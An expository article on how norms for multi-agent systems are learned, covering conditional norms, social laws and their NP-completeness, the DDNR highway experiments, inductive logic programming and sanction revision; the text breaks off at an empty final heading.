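# Learning norms for agent communities from past behaviour and simulated outcomes

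## Norms and the ways they can be learned

A multi-agent system is a group of autonomous agents, such as programs, robots, vehicles or people, that act in a shared environment. In road traffic, for example, each driver has their own destination, and each driver's choices change what the others can do. The designer usually wants the system as a whole to achieve a *system objective*, such as few collisions, short journeys or low emissions. One way to achieve it is to give the agents *norms*, which are rules about what an agent must, must not or may do in given circumstances. The norms in force at any one time make up the *normative system*.

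Human designers have usually written the norms for agent communities. Since the 1990s, researchers have also built methods that propose norms automatically, using mathematical models of the agents, records of their behaviour, the experience of similar communities, or simulations of a norm's effects.

### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

A norm can make an action obligatory, prohibited or permitted. Deontic logic, the logic of these notions, defines them in terms of one another, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) sets out the standard equivalences. An action is prohibited if agents are obliged not to do it, and permitted if there is no such obligation. A designer could in principle use obligations alone, but permissions are useful for exceptions. For example, a set of norms might ban speeding but permit it in a medical emergency. On one reading,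 a driver who speeds to get a patient to hospital has still broken the ban, though with good reason, while on another the permission suspends the ban and there is no violation. A method that learns by counting violations will therefore get different totals from the same behaviour depending on which reading its designer chose.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish norms from constraints, which leave an agent no choice. Agents must be able to violate a norm, and a norm has to tolerate exceptions. Norms also differ from conventions, which *Engineering the emergence of norms*, a 2017 review by Haynes, Luck and colleagues, describes as stable patterns of behaviour that carry no obligation. If everyone in an office happens to eat at noon, that is a convention. It becomes a norm once colleagues start to object to the person who eats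 at one.

The objection is a *sanction*. In work on software agents, the word usually means a penalty for breaking a norm, typically a fine. Some papers use it more widely. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) counts any utterance or act that conveys approval or disapproval, including praise.

### Punishing violations or making them impossible

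A designer who wants agents to follow a rule can punish those who break it, which is called *sanctioning*, or make the rule impossible to break, which is called *regimentation*. A speed camera is a means of sanctioning, while a device that cuts the engine's power at 70 km/h is a means of regimentation. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) describes the difference using the paths a system can take from one state to the next. Regimentation closes some of these paths, while sanctioning leaves them all open and penalises agents who take the bad ones.

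Regimentation is the safer choice when the rule is right and the barrier works, but a designer can't always build the barrier. In an open system, where agents come and go and other people have programmed them, the designer may be unable to modify them. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds the problem of exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency in which a car needs to exceed the speed limit but physically cannot. Haynes and colleagues worry that regimentation limits inventiveness, since agents sometimes have to solve problems the designer didn't foresee, perhaps with abilities the designer didn't know about. Slavkovik and colleagues point out that regimentation is much easier online than in the physical world, which makes it tempting to turn every rule into a constraint when an activity goes digital. They think this can infringe people's basic rights and make society less safe.

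A designer or a learning method also has to get the size of sanctions right. If the penalty is too weak, agents ignore the norm. If it is far too strong, as in Slavkovik and colleagues' example of executing people for walking on the grass, the norm disrupts the society it is supposed to help.

### A rule for a stretch of highway

Many of the methods for learning norms need the rule in a form that a program can check. The most useful one for what follows is the *conditional norm*, which has three parts: a condition that brings the norm into effect, a state that the norm then prohibits or requires, and a deadline at which it lapses. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate it with a ten-kilometre section of highway. A car that enters the 2nd kilometre may not drive faster than 70 km/h until it reaches the 7th.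 They write this as

(km2 ∧ car, sp70, km7)

where ∧ means "and", km2 is true once the vehicle has reached the 2nd kilometre, sp70 is true when its speed is above 70 km/h, and km7 is true once it has reached the 7th.

To decide whether a car complied, the program checks its *trace*, the recorded sequence of states of its journey. Here a trace has ten states, one for each kilometre, and each state records the vehicle's position, its speed and whether it was a car or a truck. The car violated the prohibition if the condition held in one state, the car was travelling at the prohibited speed in that state or a later one, and the deadline was not reached in any state from the first through the second.

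A car that does 85 km/h in the 4th kilometre has therefore broken the rule. One that does 85 only in the 1st kilometre hasn't, because the norm is not yet in effect, and neither has one that waits until the 8th. A truck can do 85 the whole way because the condition covers only cars. The test gives one verdict per trace, so speeding for five kilometres gets the same result as speeding for one.

Unlike a prohibition, an obligation is violated when a required action is not done in time. For example, a norm might require a car that enters the 2nd kilometre to switch on its headlights before the 7th, and the driver violates it by reaching the 7th without having done so.

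Small differences in the definition can change what counts as a violation. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) used a slightly different test for prohibitions, in which a deadline prevents a violation only if it falls strictly between the condition and the offence. A car that first exceeds 70 km/h in the same state where it reaches the 7th kilometre is therefore in violation under the 2021 version but not under the 2022 version.

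*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts the explicit rules of classic multi-agent systems, which an agent's reasoning engine can process directly, with the norms people give to agents built on language models. These norms are mostly sentences in a prompt, added to the dispositions an agent has from training, and they work more by guiding the agent beforehand than by punishing it afterwards. Rules in ordinary language are easier to write than formulas but harder to check. When every agent in a community receives the same list of such rules, researchers call the list a *constitution*.

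### Why good norms are hard to write by hand

The designer of the highway rules did not build the cars, and in an open system the agents' internal workings are unknown. Dell'Anna and colleagues therefore treat the vehicles as black boxes. A designer who doesn't know how the agents decide cannot fully predict how they will respond to a new limit or fine.

A norm cannot always demand what the designer wants. "No collisions" is a good objective for a road but a poor rule, because whether a car collides also depends on other cars and the weather, which its driver doesn't control. The designer has to find something that drivers do control, such as speed or distance, and that is connected with collisions. Without data the designer has to guess at this connection, but data can reveal it, for instance if collisions always occur at high speed.

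The guess can be badly wrong even for a simple road. The 2018 paper by Dell'Anna and colleagues gives a made-up example in which a designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on a 10 km road, but the norm in force limits cars to 15 km/h, with a €10,000 fine for violations. The road takes 40 minutes at 15 km/h, so every driver who obeys the norm fails to meet the objective, and the heavy fine ensures that nearly all drivers obey.

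A norm that was right at the start may also stop being right, because designers cannot foresee every state a system will reach and people's goals change.

Finally, a rule has to be enforceable with the information that exists. In *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search*, Kong, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that language models asked to draft workplace rules from a stated goal tend to produce fluent policies that depend on evidence nobody records. In their restaurant example, an attendance rule might call for verbal staff testimony when the system stores only a log of check-ins. Their remedy is to settle five things before writing any prose: whom the rule covers, what triggers it, what it requires, which records will serve as evidence, and what procedure follows. The average quality score of the drafts rose from 68.8% to 81.0%. A language model assigned the scores using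 criteria such as specificity and readability, so they measure how well the rules were drafted rather than whether the rules are good.

Finding a norm that fits a set of records perfectly is hard even for a computer. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

### Identifying, synthesising and revising norms

"Learning norms" can refer to three different tasks.

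*Norm identification* is a newcomer's task of working out which norms a community already has. The newcomer can observe what members do and what they punish, but both can mislead. *Reading the Room* (2026) stresses that sanctions often don't show which rule the offender broke, and that communities enforce many arbitrary rules, such as dress codes, which nobody could work out from first principles. Regular behaviour is weak evidence by itself, because it may be only a convention. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) makes this criticism of research on societies of language-model agents, where some researchers conclude that a norm has emerged because the agents' behaviour converges, without measuring what the agents expect of one another. Some norms are also difficult to put into words at all. Leibo and colleagues call these implicit norms, and give the example of how close to stand to someone in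 conversation.

An identified norm is not necessarily good. Haynes and colleagues recall that army officers once felt obliged to fight duels, and many did so illegally. Even a method that identified norms perfectly would, if applied to those officers, identify duelling as a duty.

*Norm synthesis* means producing new norms intended to achieve a system objective. Unlike identification, it needs a statement of what the designer wants, or at least examples of good and bad outcomes. *Norm revision* changes a norm already in force, usually as little as possible, so that it serves the objective better. Small changes are attractive when people have already accepted the existing rule. The border between synthesis and revision is not firm, and *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020) includes updating norms in its definition of synthesis.

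A revision can weaken a norm so that it prohibits less, strengthen it so that it prohibits more, or alter it so that it prohibits something different. The 15 km/h limit needs weakening, and the 2018 paper lists several ways to do it. The designer could raise the limit to 20 km/h, which would cut the journey to 30 minutes. The limit could end halfway along the road. It could apply only in heavy traffic, though drivers who obeyed it would then still miss the 35-minute target. The designer could also keep the limit but cut the fine from €10,000 to €5, which would serve the objective, though only by leading more drivers to break the rule.

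### Before the system runs, or while it runs

Norms can be synthesised *off-line*, at design time or in a separate process outside the system, or *on-line*, while the agents interact. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017) traces the off-line approach to Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, and notes that its norms are typically hard-wired into the agents and cannot adapt. These methods generally assume a complete model of what the agents can do, but they let the designer find a bad rule before it affects anyone. On-line methods can respond when the environment changes and old norms become irrelevant, but they rely partly on evidence from real failures in the running system.

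Researchers use "on-line" for two different arrangements. In the first, a central component monitors the agents and issues norms to them. In the second, norms emerge without a central component as agents copy whatever strategy works best, but studies of this arrangement typically assume that the agents are cooperative or meet some minimum standard of behaviour. The 2022 method of Dell'Anna and colleagues is of the first kind. It collects traces from the running highway, and a separate module uses them to revise the rules.

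### From evidence to a norm in force

The steps are roughly the same for every task. Someone gathers evidence, proposes a candidate norm, estimates its effects, adopts it, and watches the result. On the highway, this means recording journeys, proposing a limit of 70 km/h between the 2nd and 7th kilometres, checking how well it separates good journeys from bad ones, announcing the limit and the fine to drivers, and recording more journeys. Identification follows these steps too if "adopt" means that the newcomer starts to follow the rule. Haynes and colleagues describe a similar sequence for norms that arise spontaneously, where the designer detects a pattern, evaluates it, and then encourages or discourages it. They add that even an established norm needs periodic re-evaluation.

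Observed behaviour includes violations, which can have different meanings. Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish four cases: a taxi that speeds to save time, a taxi that speeds with a sick passenger, an activist who openly breaks a rule in order to change it, and an owner whose car speeds to show that fines don't matter to him. They would treat only the activist's violation as a signal for reform. Their proposal is conceptual and they ran no experiment on it, but it identifies a real problem for automatic methods, because a simple count of violations treats all four the same.

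The methods differ most in the evidence they start from. A proof shows that a norm guarantees the objective in every behaviour that a mathematical model allows. Labelled records are traces that a person or a program has marked as good or bad for the objective. Observed sanctions indicate what a community punishes, and so which norms it probably has. Stored cases pair past problems with the rules that dealt with them, and *case-based reasoning* retrieves a similar case and adapts its solution. Simulations let a designer test a rule on artificial agents before it is used. Studies of people record how groups and online communities behave under actual rules.

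Each of these gives a measure for comparing candidate norms, and the measure always leaves something out. A *side effect* is a consequence of a norm that this measure does not count. Dell'Anna and colleagues (2021) give the example of a norm that achieves its objective but restricts the agents' freedom more than necessary. Whether a consequence is a side effect depends on the measure. If a designer picks a speed limit purely to reduce collisions, longer journeys are a side effect. In the highway experiment, the labels combined each vehicle's emissions with its travel time, so slow journeys counted against a rule but collisions did not.

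## What can be proved about finding a norm

Some researchers have tried to prove, before any agent runs, that a norm will achieve its objective.

### Social laws

The idea grew out of work on mobile robots. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) uses the example of a building with about a hundred robots, each programmed by a different person. No programmer can foresee every encounter, and robots that negotiate whenever they meet might have to do so at every step. The alternative is a *social law*, a set of restrictions that every programmer obeys and can rely on the others to obey. For instance, if all robots keep to the right of the path, they never meet head-on and don't need to negotiate.

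Shoham and Tennenholtz proved what such laws achieve on an n × n grid, where two robots on the same square count as a collision. Under their simplest law, all robots follow one winding route through every square. They never collide, but on a 100 × 100 grid a robot may need nearly 10,000 steps to reach the square next to it. A better law is for robots that can detect their immediate neighbours. Robots travel between blocks of the grid on a coarse network of one-way streets, where the first to arrive at a junction has priority, and follow a fixed routine inside the blocks. They again never collide, and a trip that would take t time units on an empty grid takes about t + 2n. A trip of length n takes about three times as long as it would without other robots. The guarantee applies to large grids with few robots, whose number may grow no faster than the square root of n.

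They wrote these laws by hand. They had to define a good law before they could ask whether a computer could find one. The designer picks out *focal states*, the ones that agents may want to move between. A law is *useful* if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that is certain to take it to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law. A law can fail this test by being too loose to stop other agents from foiling the plan, or so strict that it bans moves the agent needs. For example, banning all movement would prevent every collision but would also stop robots from reaching their destinations.

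Finding a useful law is *NP-complete*, a result first published in 1992. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, meaning in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if a quick way of solving it would also give a quick way of solving every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

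Social laws are easy to check but hard to find because their restrictions interact. In the cases Shoham and Tennenholtz constructed for their proof, an action moves an agent forward only if the law bans another particular action, which the agent may need later.

### Easier and harder versions of the problem

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and some systems are easier. Shoham and Tennenholtz found that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when a robot's state splits into a small number of parts, such as location, orientation and arm position, and only a few laws affect each part. It can also be solved in polynomial time for agents with few options in each state if the number of focal states is fixed, the plans between them are short, and each plan always passes through the same states. If any of these three conditions on focal states and plans fails, the problem is NP-complete.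 Even then, a slow search may be acceptable because the designer has to find the law only once.

The difficulty of finding a norm also depends on the objective. *Social laws in alternating time* (van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, 2007) treats the search for a social law as a problem in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which can express what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) summarises the result that deciding whether a suitable law exists is NP-complete for arbitrary ATL objectives but takes polynomial time for propositional ones. A propositional objective describes a single state, such as "no two robots are on the same square".

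In *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, Galimullin and Kuijer (2024) allow the laws themselves to contain conditions written in ATL. For example, a law could let a truck enter a tunnel only while the emergency services can reach the far end. The problem remains NP-complete with these richer laws.

Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, describe a producer who can serve one customer at a time and two customers who keep ordering. A fixed norm can forbid serving the first customer, the second, or neither. Either ban shuts one customer out for good, and with no ban the producer may still ignore one of them forever. Making the producer alternate solves the problem, but the norm then needs a memory of whose turn it is. Finding a norm with memory is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

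*A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) reviews the field and finds complexity results ranging from NP-complete to beyond EXPTIME. Few of the works it covers use heuristics, which are faster but don't guarantee a perfect answer.

### The assumptions behind the guarantees

All these methods need a complete model of the system, including every state it can reach, every action open to each agent, and the possible effects of those actions. A designer might have such a model for a warehouse of identical robots, but not for a highway of vehicles whose workings are unknown. The guarantee also depends on the model being accurate. If a robot's wheels can slip and the model leaves this out, robots that obey the law may still collide. Researchers continue to widen the range of models, and *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026)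 covers environments where chance plays a part.

The guarantees for social laws also depend on every agent obeying. Shoham and Tennenholtz left for later work the question of how vulnerable a society would be to rogue agents. Three decades later, *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) still describes unconditional obedience as the field's basic assumption, and asks why a self-interested agent would follow a law that lowers its returns.

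Some researchers assume instead that agents follow their own interests, which makes the search harder. For norms with a memory, Dell'Anna and colleagues cite a result that deciding whether some norm can achieve the objective in at least one Nash equilibrium is complete for doubly exponential time. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone.

### Finding a norm in labelled records

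In 2021, Dell'Anna and colleagues posed a version of the problem that needs records instead of a model. The input is a set of traces labelled good or bad. The task is to find a conditional norm that every bad trace violates and no good trace violates.

The norm has the same three parts as the highway rule. A formula can describe any set of recorded states, so choosing the parts means choosing three sets of states: the condition C, the deadline D, and either the prohibited states P or the required states O.

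- A trace violates a prohibition if it has a state from C and, at the same point or later, a state from P, with no state from D strictly between them.
- A trace violates an obligation if it has a state from C and, at the same point or later, a state from D, with no state from O anywhere from the first to the second, both included.

(The formal definition of an obligation puts the deadline in the last state of the trace. This looks like a misprint, because the paper's own restatement in terms of sets matches the version given here.)

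Three yes-or-no properties, such as whether a vehicle is a truck, give 8 possible states and 256 sets of states, and so over 33 million ways to fill in a prohibition or an obligation. A fourth property raises that number to more than 500 trillion. A program can quickly check any one norm against the traces, but Dell'Anna and colleagues proved that finding one that fits is NP-complete.

### Where the difficulty comes from

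The proof turns any instance of 3SAT into a norm-finding problem. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of logical clauses can all be true together, where each clause has at most three parts, such as "x1 or x2 or not x3". It is NP-complete, so a quick way to find norms could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

The traces use two states, s and t, plus two more, uᵢ and vᵢ, for each variable xᵢ. The trace (s, t) is bad, and the one-state traces (s) and (t) are good. A prohibition can fit all three only if its condition set contains s and its prohibited set contains t. Other short good traces keep the u and v states out of both sets, so the only remaining choice is which u and v states are deadlines.

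Each variable xᵢ has a good trace (s, vᵢ, uᵢ, t), which avoids a violation only if vᵢ or uᵢ is a deadline. It also has a bad trace (s, vᵢ, t, s, uᵢ, t), which is a violation only if at least one of them is not a deadline. Exactly one must therefore be a deadline, and this choice can represent the truth value of xᵢ, with uᵢ as the deadline if xᵢ is true and vᵢ if it is false.

Finally, each clause becomes a good trace. For example, "x1 or x2 or not x3" becomes (s, u₁, u₂, v₃, t). This trace avoids a violation only if at least one of its three middle states is a deadline, meaning that at least one part of the clause is true. A norm that fits all the traces exists exactly when the clauses can all be true at once.

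With 30 variables there are over a billion ways to choose the deadlines, and each choice of state affects every trace that contains it. A deadline that allows one good journey may also allow a bad one, or rule out a choice needed to allow another good journey. The proof for obligations is similar, except that the choice is which states to require.

Records of real journeys don't usually encode logic problems, so a heuristic may still do well on them. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest testing a limited number of candidate norms and keeping the most accurate. Some run-time methods avoid searching the whole state space by dealing only with conflicts that occur.

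### Traces that no norm can separate

Sometimes no norm fits the records. Dell'Anna and colleagues give the example of a good trace (s1, s2, s3) and a bad trace (s1, s1, s2, s3), which differ only in the repeated first state.

If the bad trace violates a prohibition, it has a state from C and, at the same point or later, a state from P, with no deadline between them. The good trace has the same two states in the same order, and leaving out a repeated s1 cannot put a deadline between them. If the violation involved only the s1 states, then s1 is in both C and P, so the single s1 in the good trace is a violation by itself. The good trace therefore violates the prohibition too. The same holds for obligations, because leaving out a state cannot add one that the norm requires. Using several norms doesn't help, since the good trace would violate any of them that the bad trace violates.

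A conditional norm cannot measure how long a state lasts. Suppose a camera records cars once a minute and s1 means "on the bridge". The bad trace belongs to a car that was on the bridge for two readings instead of one, and no conditional norm over these states can prohibit that. The designer would also have to record, for example, whether the car was already on the bridge a minute ago.

### Using several norms or revising an old one

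Other records need more than one norm. Suppose cars that enter a car park by the north gate should leave by the east exit, and cars that enter by the south gate should leave by the west exit. Each state records only which gate or exit the car is at. A single prohibition that catches both kinds of mistake must have both gates in its condition and both exits among its prohibited states, so it also catches every car that leaves by the correct exit. Two prohibitions, one for each gate, catch all the cars that leave by the wrong exit and no others.

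Dell'Anna and colleagues proved that if any set of norms fits the records, then some set with no more norms than there are bad traces also fits. The designer can keep one norm to catch each bad trace and drop the rest without making any good trace a violation. But a set this large may be little more than a list of past incidents, with one rule for each. Finding a set of norms within a given size is also NP-complete.

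Deciding whether an existing norm can be revised to fit the traces, while staying within a given distance of the original, is also NP-complete, even though the program has somewhere to start. Dell'Anna and colleagues measure this distance, for example, by counting the alternatives that a revision adds to or removes from the norm's formulas. If the permitted distance is large enough to reach every norm, revision becomes the same problem as synthesis.

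The proof relies on that unlimited distance, so it doesn't show that small repairs are hard. If the records contain 100 different states and a norm is three lists of states, a program can try all 300 ways to add or remove one state and all 44,850 ways to make two such changes.

### Fitting past records and improving future behaviour

A norm that fits every record may still be the wrong one. In another example from Dell'Anna and colleagues, trucks sometimes crash at the bottom of a steep street with a blind corner. The bad traces show trucks going faster than 15 mph on the steep stretch, while the good ones show a slow truck there, a fast car there, and a fast truck elsewhere. One prohibition that fits bars a truck that enters the stretch from exceeding 15 mph on the stretch until it leaves. Another drops the words "on the stretch". The two agree on all five recorded journeys, so the records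 give no reason to prefer either. They disagree about a truck that is going faster than 15 mph in the first state after it leaves. Only the second prohibits this, because a prohibition still applies in the state where its deadline, here leaving the stretch, is reached.

The labels also don't include the reasons the bad journeys went badly. Dell'Anna and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot generate provably correct revisions without knowing how norms and objectives are causally related. They contrast this with inductive logic programming methods, which can prove revisions correct because the designer states the desired outcomes in the same language as the norms. An objective such as "no accidents" cannot be stated that way. If truck drivers respond to the 15 mph limit by switching to another steep street, crashes may continue there, even though the norm still classifies all five original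 journeys correctly.

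## Learning norms from behaviour labelled good or bad

Finding a norm that fits every labelled trace is NP-complete and sometimes impossible, so a practical method has to accept some mistakes. In 2022, Dell'Anna and colleagues published Data-Driven Norm Revision (DDNR), a method that starts from the norms already in force and looks for revisions that misclassify less of the recorded behaviour.

DDNR treats the vehicles as black boxes and works only from their recorded journeys, which an outside evaluator has labelled good or bad. It does not receive the reasons for the labels, and it treats every label as correct.

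### Treating a norm as a classifier

A norm divides traces into those that comply with it and those that violate it, and DDNR compares this division with the labels. Dell'Anna and colleagues illustrate this with four traces, a norm n and a revised norm n′.

| Trace | Label | Under n | Result for n | Under n′ | Result for n′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ₁ | good | complies | true positive | complies | true positive |
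| γ₂ | bad | complies | false positive | violates | true negative |
| γ₃ | good | violates | false negative | complies | true positive |
| γ₄ | bad | violates | true negative | violates | true negative |

A "positive" is a journey that the norm allows, so a false positive is a bad journey that it allows and a false negative is a good journey that it prohibits. Norm n makes one mistake of each kind. It classifies two of the four journeys correctly, so its *accuracy* is 50%. Norm n′ corrects both mistakes by prohibiting γ₂ and allowing γ₃, so its accuracy is 100%.

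With more traces, it is easier to count how many fall under each of the four results. These counts form a *confusion matrix*. Another example from the paper uses three candidate norms to classify six good and six bad traces.

| Candidate | Good, allowed | Good, prohibited | Bad, allowed | Bad, prohibited | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n₁ | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 75% |
| n₂ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
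| n₃ | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 67% |

DDNR would choose n₁, but only n₃ prohibits all the bad journeys. If a bad journey meant a fatal crash, a designer might well prefer n₃, even though it also prohibits four of the six good ones. The designer can replace accuracy with a measure that weights the two kinds of mistake differently. Dell'Anna and colleagues used accuracy because they made no claim about which kind is worse.

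### Proposing revisions and choosing one

DDNR first generates candidates, a step the paper calls synthesis. It makes each of a norm's three parts more specific by adding something with "and", or less specific by adding something with "or". An example of a norm is the highway rule (km2 ∧ car, sp70, km7), which bars cars from exceeding 70 km/h between the 2nd and 7th kilometres.

- To weaken it, DDNR could make the condition km2 ∧ car ∧ km3, so that the rule starts a kilometre later. It could make the prohibited state sp70 ∧ sp80, which raises the limit to 80 km/h, or the deadline km7 ∨ km5, which ends the rule at the 5th kilometre.
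- To strengthen it, DDNR could add "or a truck that has reached the 2nd kilometre" to the condition. It could make the prohibited state sp70 ∨ sp60, which lowers the limit to 60 km/h, or the deadline km7 ∧ km9, which extends the rule to the 9th kilometre.

An alteration can combine changes of both kinds.

DDNR takes the additions from the recorded traces. To weaken a norm, it uses journeys that violated the norm. For example, it can set an earlier deadline using conditions that held between the moment the norm took effect and the violation, so that the revised norm lapses before the violation occurs. To strengthen a norm, it uses journeys that complied. It can lower a speed limit, for instance, using the speeds that vehicles reached while the norm applied to them. DDNR does not use the labels at this stage, so many of the candidates are worse than the original norm.

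The number of possible additions doubles with each extra property, so DDNR has to limit them. In the highway experiment, DDNR used at most eight values of a property such as speed, choosing those closest to the existing norm. This can exclude the best revision. If the current speed limit is 10 km/h and the right one is 30, the eight nearest recorded speeds might go no higher than 24. A designer could run DDNR again on the revised norm, but this brought no further improvement in the experiment.

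In the selection step, DDNR scores the candidate norms against the labels and keeps the most accurate. If there are too many to score, it scores only a random sample. The original norm is among the options, so the norm it keeps is never less accurate on the records than the original.

### The highway experiment

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested DDNR on a ten-kilometre highway in SUMO, a traffic simulator. Cars and trucks entered in roughly equal numbers. Three quarters of the drivers always obeyed the norm in force, while the rest ignored it and drove as fast as possible, as if they could afford the fine.

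The researchers ran 100 simulations, each with a randomly chosen speed norm, and recorded 1,500 journeys in each. A journey counted as good if the vehicle's CO2 emissions never reached 100 grams per second and it covered the ten kilometres in under 450 seconds, which requires an average speed above 80 km/h. DDNR then revised each norm in three ways. For comparison, the researchers picked candidates at random.

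| Norms | Average accuracy, random candidate | Average accuracy, most accurate candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened | 52% | 56% |
| Strengthened | 51% | 75% |
| Altered | 51% | 78% |

The original norms averaged 54% accuracy, little better than a norm that prohibited nothing. Such a norm would have averaged 52.5%, because that was the average share of journeys that were good. Most of the random norms were too loose, and only about 7% of journeys violated them, so there was little to gain from weakening them further. A quarter of the altered norms were at least 89% accurate, while the worst was 52% accurate.

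A revised norm might simply have fitted the peculiarities of the journeys it came from. To check, the researchers repeated the alteration using only three quarters of each data set and scored the results on the remaining quarter. Accuracy was again 78%. But those journeys took place under the same original norm, in the same traffic. On new journeys with no norm in force, the altered norms scored 59%, compared with 50% for the originals. The improvement had shrunk from 24 percentage points to 9. (The paper's conclusion gives improvements of about 30% and 13%, which don't match its tables.)

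The researchers also ran simulations with two norms in force, a speed limit and a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead. When DDNR revised each norm separately, their average accuracy rose from 50% to 74%. When it chose the two revisions together, accuracy rose from 47% to 68% on a different measure, which accounts for how both norms classify each journey. These results can't be compared directly, but the paper's confusion matrices allow a rough comparison. If a journey counts as prohibited when it breaks either norm, the separate revisions classified about 80% of journeys correctly and the joint revisions about 74%. The joint revisions prohibited fewer good journeys, on average about 38 out of 733, compared with about 92 for the separate revisions.

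### Better classification is not better traffic

Dell'Anna and colleagues scored the revised norms on recorded journeys but left simulating traffic under those norms for future work. The experiment therefore shows that DDNR finds norms that better distinguish good journeys from bad ones. It doesn't show whether the revised norms reduce emissions or travel times, and drivers may behave differently under a new norm.

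The paper describes a case in which DDNR would revise a norm in the wrong direction. Suppose a speed limit is so low that nearly all journeys are slow. The evaluator labels these journeys bad, although nearly all of them comply with the norm. The records then contain only one kind of mistake, bad journeys that the norm allows. DDNR can correct this only by making the norm stricter, when the designer should be raising the limit.

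Something similar may have happened in the experiment. In at least one simulation, strengthening raised a norm's accuracy by 88 percentage points. Strengthening can only turn compliant journeys into violations, so the new norm must have prohibited at least 88% of the journeys in that simulation. A norm that prohibits nearly every journey classifies journeys very accurately when nearly all of them are bad, but drivers can learn little from it about what a good journey would look like.

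Some results are poor simply because the norms cannot include every factor that matters. A vehicle's emissions depend on its acceleration as well as its speed, so no speed limit can perfectly separate clean journeys from dirty ones.

### Learning from a designer's examples

Inductive logic programming instead treats records as examples and searches for logical rules that account for them, given some background facts. For instance, if two birds fly, it may produce the rule that birds fly, and if a penguin does not, it can add an exception.

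Corapi, Russo and colleagues (2011), in *Normative Design using Inductive Learning*, applied this to norms. The designer writes *use cases*, each of which gives a sequence of events and the verdicts the rules should give, such as which events are violations. If the existing rules give different verdicts, the program searches for the smallest revision that corrects them. The size of a revision is the number of steps it takes, such as adding a condition to a rule, removing a condition, or deleting a whole rule. The designer then chooses among the proposed revisions.

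The case study is a file-sharing community in which each agent holds some blocks of a file. Agents must share a block between downloads, except for VIPs, who can download freely. Alice, Bob and Charlie make six downloads in total. Only the last should be a violation, because Alice has downloaded twice without sharing in between. Charlie does the same earlier, but he is a VIP.

The draft rules had no exception for VIPs, and a typo made the rule that recognises downloads apply only to agents who download from themselves. The program's first proposal added the exception but removed the typo by deleting the whole condition that contained it. Every verdict in the use case was now correct, but the rules also produced violations at every step for downloads that nobody had made. The designer had listed particular violations that should not occur but had forgotten to exclude the rest.

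After the designer added that requirement and specified that Alice's violation should count as misuse, the program corrected the typing error and wrote a new rule defining misuse. The revision took 23 seconds on a desktop computer.

Corapi and colleagues show that, if the intended rules are among those the program may consider, it will find them given a complete set of use cases. They call this an ideal case, since designers rarely have a complete set. With fewer examples, several revisions of the rules usually fit. *Handling Change in Normative Specifications* (Athakravi, Corapi and colleagues, 2013) describes a library system that fails to report a violation when someone tries to borrow a book. The missing rule might depend on the borrower already having the maximum number of books, the book being for reference only, or both.

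To narrow down the revisions, Athakravi and colleagues use a program that looks for consequences that only some revisions have. The designer then judges these consequences, which eliminates some of the revisions. In the library, for example, the designer could consider whether someone with nothing on loan may borrow a reference book. If not, a limit on the number of loans cannot be enough. They demonstrated the method on the same file-sharing community, as a proof of concept.

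Inductive logic programming requires the designer to know which acts should be violations, while DDNR's evaluator only has to know which journeys turned out well. In return, the revisions it produces are provably correct, but only in the sense that they agree with the designer's use cases. If sharing one block per download is too little to keep the file available, rules that perfectly match use cases requiring only that much will not keep it available either.

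### Changing the fine instead of the rule

Sometimes a rule is sound but its sanction needs to change. Dell'Anna and colleagues (2018) describe a road where drivers must stay below 50 km/h to keep the neighbourhood quiet, but the fine is only €5 and many drivers ignore the limit. The designer could extend the limit to the surrounding area, so that drivers don't accelerate noisily as soon as they leave the road, or allow only scooters, assuming that these can't exceed 50 km/h. The designer could also keep the rule and raise the fine to €10,000.

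*Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) automates the last option. The method uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable depends on those pointing to it. The network is trained on data from the running system to estimate how obeying or violating a norm is related to achieving the objective. If the neighbourhood is usually quiet when drivers obey the limit, a larger fine looks worthwhile. If an objective is usually achieved when drivers break a norm, a smaller fine may be better.

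The method also has to predict how drivers will react to a new fine, so it needs an estimate of their preferences, such as how much they would pay to save ten minutes. DDNR doesn't need this information. In a traffic simulator, the 2020 method quickly found the best revisions of the initial norms. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) tested an earlier version in the same way. That version settled on a revision faster than search methods that didn't use what the network had learned.

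Unlike DDNR in the highway experiment, this method revises the sanctions while the system is running, so it can keep collecting data under the fines it has just set.

### When the records point to the wrong cause

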